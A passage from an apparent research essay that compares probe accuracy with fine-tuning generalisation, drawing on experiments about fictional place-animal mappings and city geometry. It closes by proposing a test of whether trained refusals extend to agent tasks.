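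Mehri and Schütze's probe would not show this difference in speed. It scales its 16 inputs to equal variance, so a weak part counts as much as a strong one if both are among the 16 directions, while a weak part outside them doesn't count at all. For a short fine-tuning run, a probe trained on unrescaled activations for the same number of gradient steps would give a better forecast.

A longer run would fix that problem, but fine-tuning may still generalise poorly if the model has no general direction for the concept. Suppose the model has separate directions for weapons, fraud and drugs, and none for harm in general. A probe trained on all three kinds of request can add the three directions and do very well on new requests of the same kinds, but it may miss stalking, which has a direction of its own. A model fine-tuned on the same examples may miss it too. A different model with one general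 direction for harm could have the same probe accuracy and recognise stalking easily.

Testing on a random sample cannot distinguish these two models. The experimenter would have to leave out one kind of harm at a time and test the probe on it. Mehri and Schütze's design cannot include such a test, because nobody could infer the random animal for a continent missing from training. Each held-out place shares its continent with at least four training places.

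Forecasts can also fail because fine-tuning changes the activations. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small language models, differing only in random seed, on text that stated distances and other geometric relations between 5,175 cities. They fine-tuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines joining pairs of cities. In the fine-tuning examples, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. The test mixed cities from both groups, and the models' best accuracy on it ranged from 7% to 50%.

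Before fine-tuning, Yang and Park trained a linear probe to predict the angle from each model's activations. The probe's score correlated at only 0.32 with accuracy on the mixed test. It still helped find good models, since the top tenth by probe score included 7 of the 15 best, where chance would give one or two. When they added a penalty for changing the activations during fine-tuning, the correlation rose to 0.64.

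The kernel argument predicts this. Without the penalty, training could reshape a poor representation of the cities until the model fitted the training examples. The median model reached 89% accuracy on new examples of the trained kind, and many models that did well on those failed on the mixed ones. A probe on the original activations could not show how training would change them.

It is less clear why the correlation was so much higher for Mehri and Schütze, who also fine-tuned all the weights. They trained for about five steps per subject, or 1,000 steps for 200 places, while Yang and Park trained for about 33,000 steps at a higher learning rate. Mehri and Schütze also compared very different relations within a model, while Yang and Park compared models with nearly the same pretraining loss on a single task, which are much harder to rank.

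Yang and Park add some causal evidence to the correlations. They trained two poor models to match the activations of one of the best, and continued this matching during fine-tuning. Accuracy on the mixed test rose to 27% and 28%, whereas training them to imitate the good model's outputs left it at 7%. The representation therefore affects generalisation, although Yang and Park could not identify which of its properties is responsible.

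### From facts to goals

All of these experiments taught models to give correct answers. Mehri and Schütze tested facts about places, companies and people, Mao and colleagues tested arithmetic, code and simple deductions, and Yang and Park tested geometry. None trained a model to pursue or avoid something. Probe accuracy may predict less about goals, for several reasons.

A goal such as avoiding harm has to apply in many contexts, including conversation, writing code and the middle of a long task. Mehri and Schütze's animals belong to one imaginary novel, and their test changes only the wording, from an emblem "showing" an animal to a medallion "featuring" one, so it measures generalisation to new subjects within a single setting. A model could extend a refusal to thousands of new harmful questions and still not apply it when acting as an agent.

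Recognising a concept is also different from acting on it. In the crab experiment, the model only needs to recognise Munich as European and have learned the name for that group. But a model can recognise a harmful request and still help with it. Fine-tuning has to connect the concept to a choice, often against other behaviours that training has rewarded, such as following instructions.

The examples may also leave the goal undecided. Each random animal corresponds to exactly one continent, so Munich has one right answer. But a few hundred refusals may fit harm, illegality or the developer's embarrassment equally well, and we cannot tell from a probe for harm which of them the model will extend to new cases.

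A version of the crab experiment could test some of this. An experimenter could choose several dozen properties of requests, such as harm to a third party, urgency or a legal topic, and measure how accurately a probe detects each one in a pretrained model and in an untrained copy. For each property, they would fine-tune a separate copy of the pretrained model on examples from ordinary conversation to refuse requests with that property. They would then test each fine-tuned copy on agent tasks and on kinds of case left out of training, and compare its refusals with both probe scores for that property.
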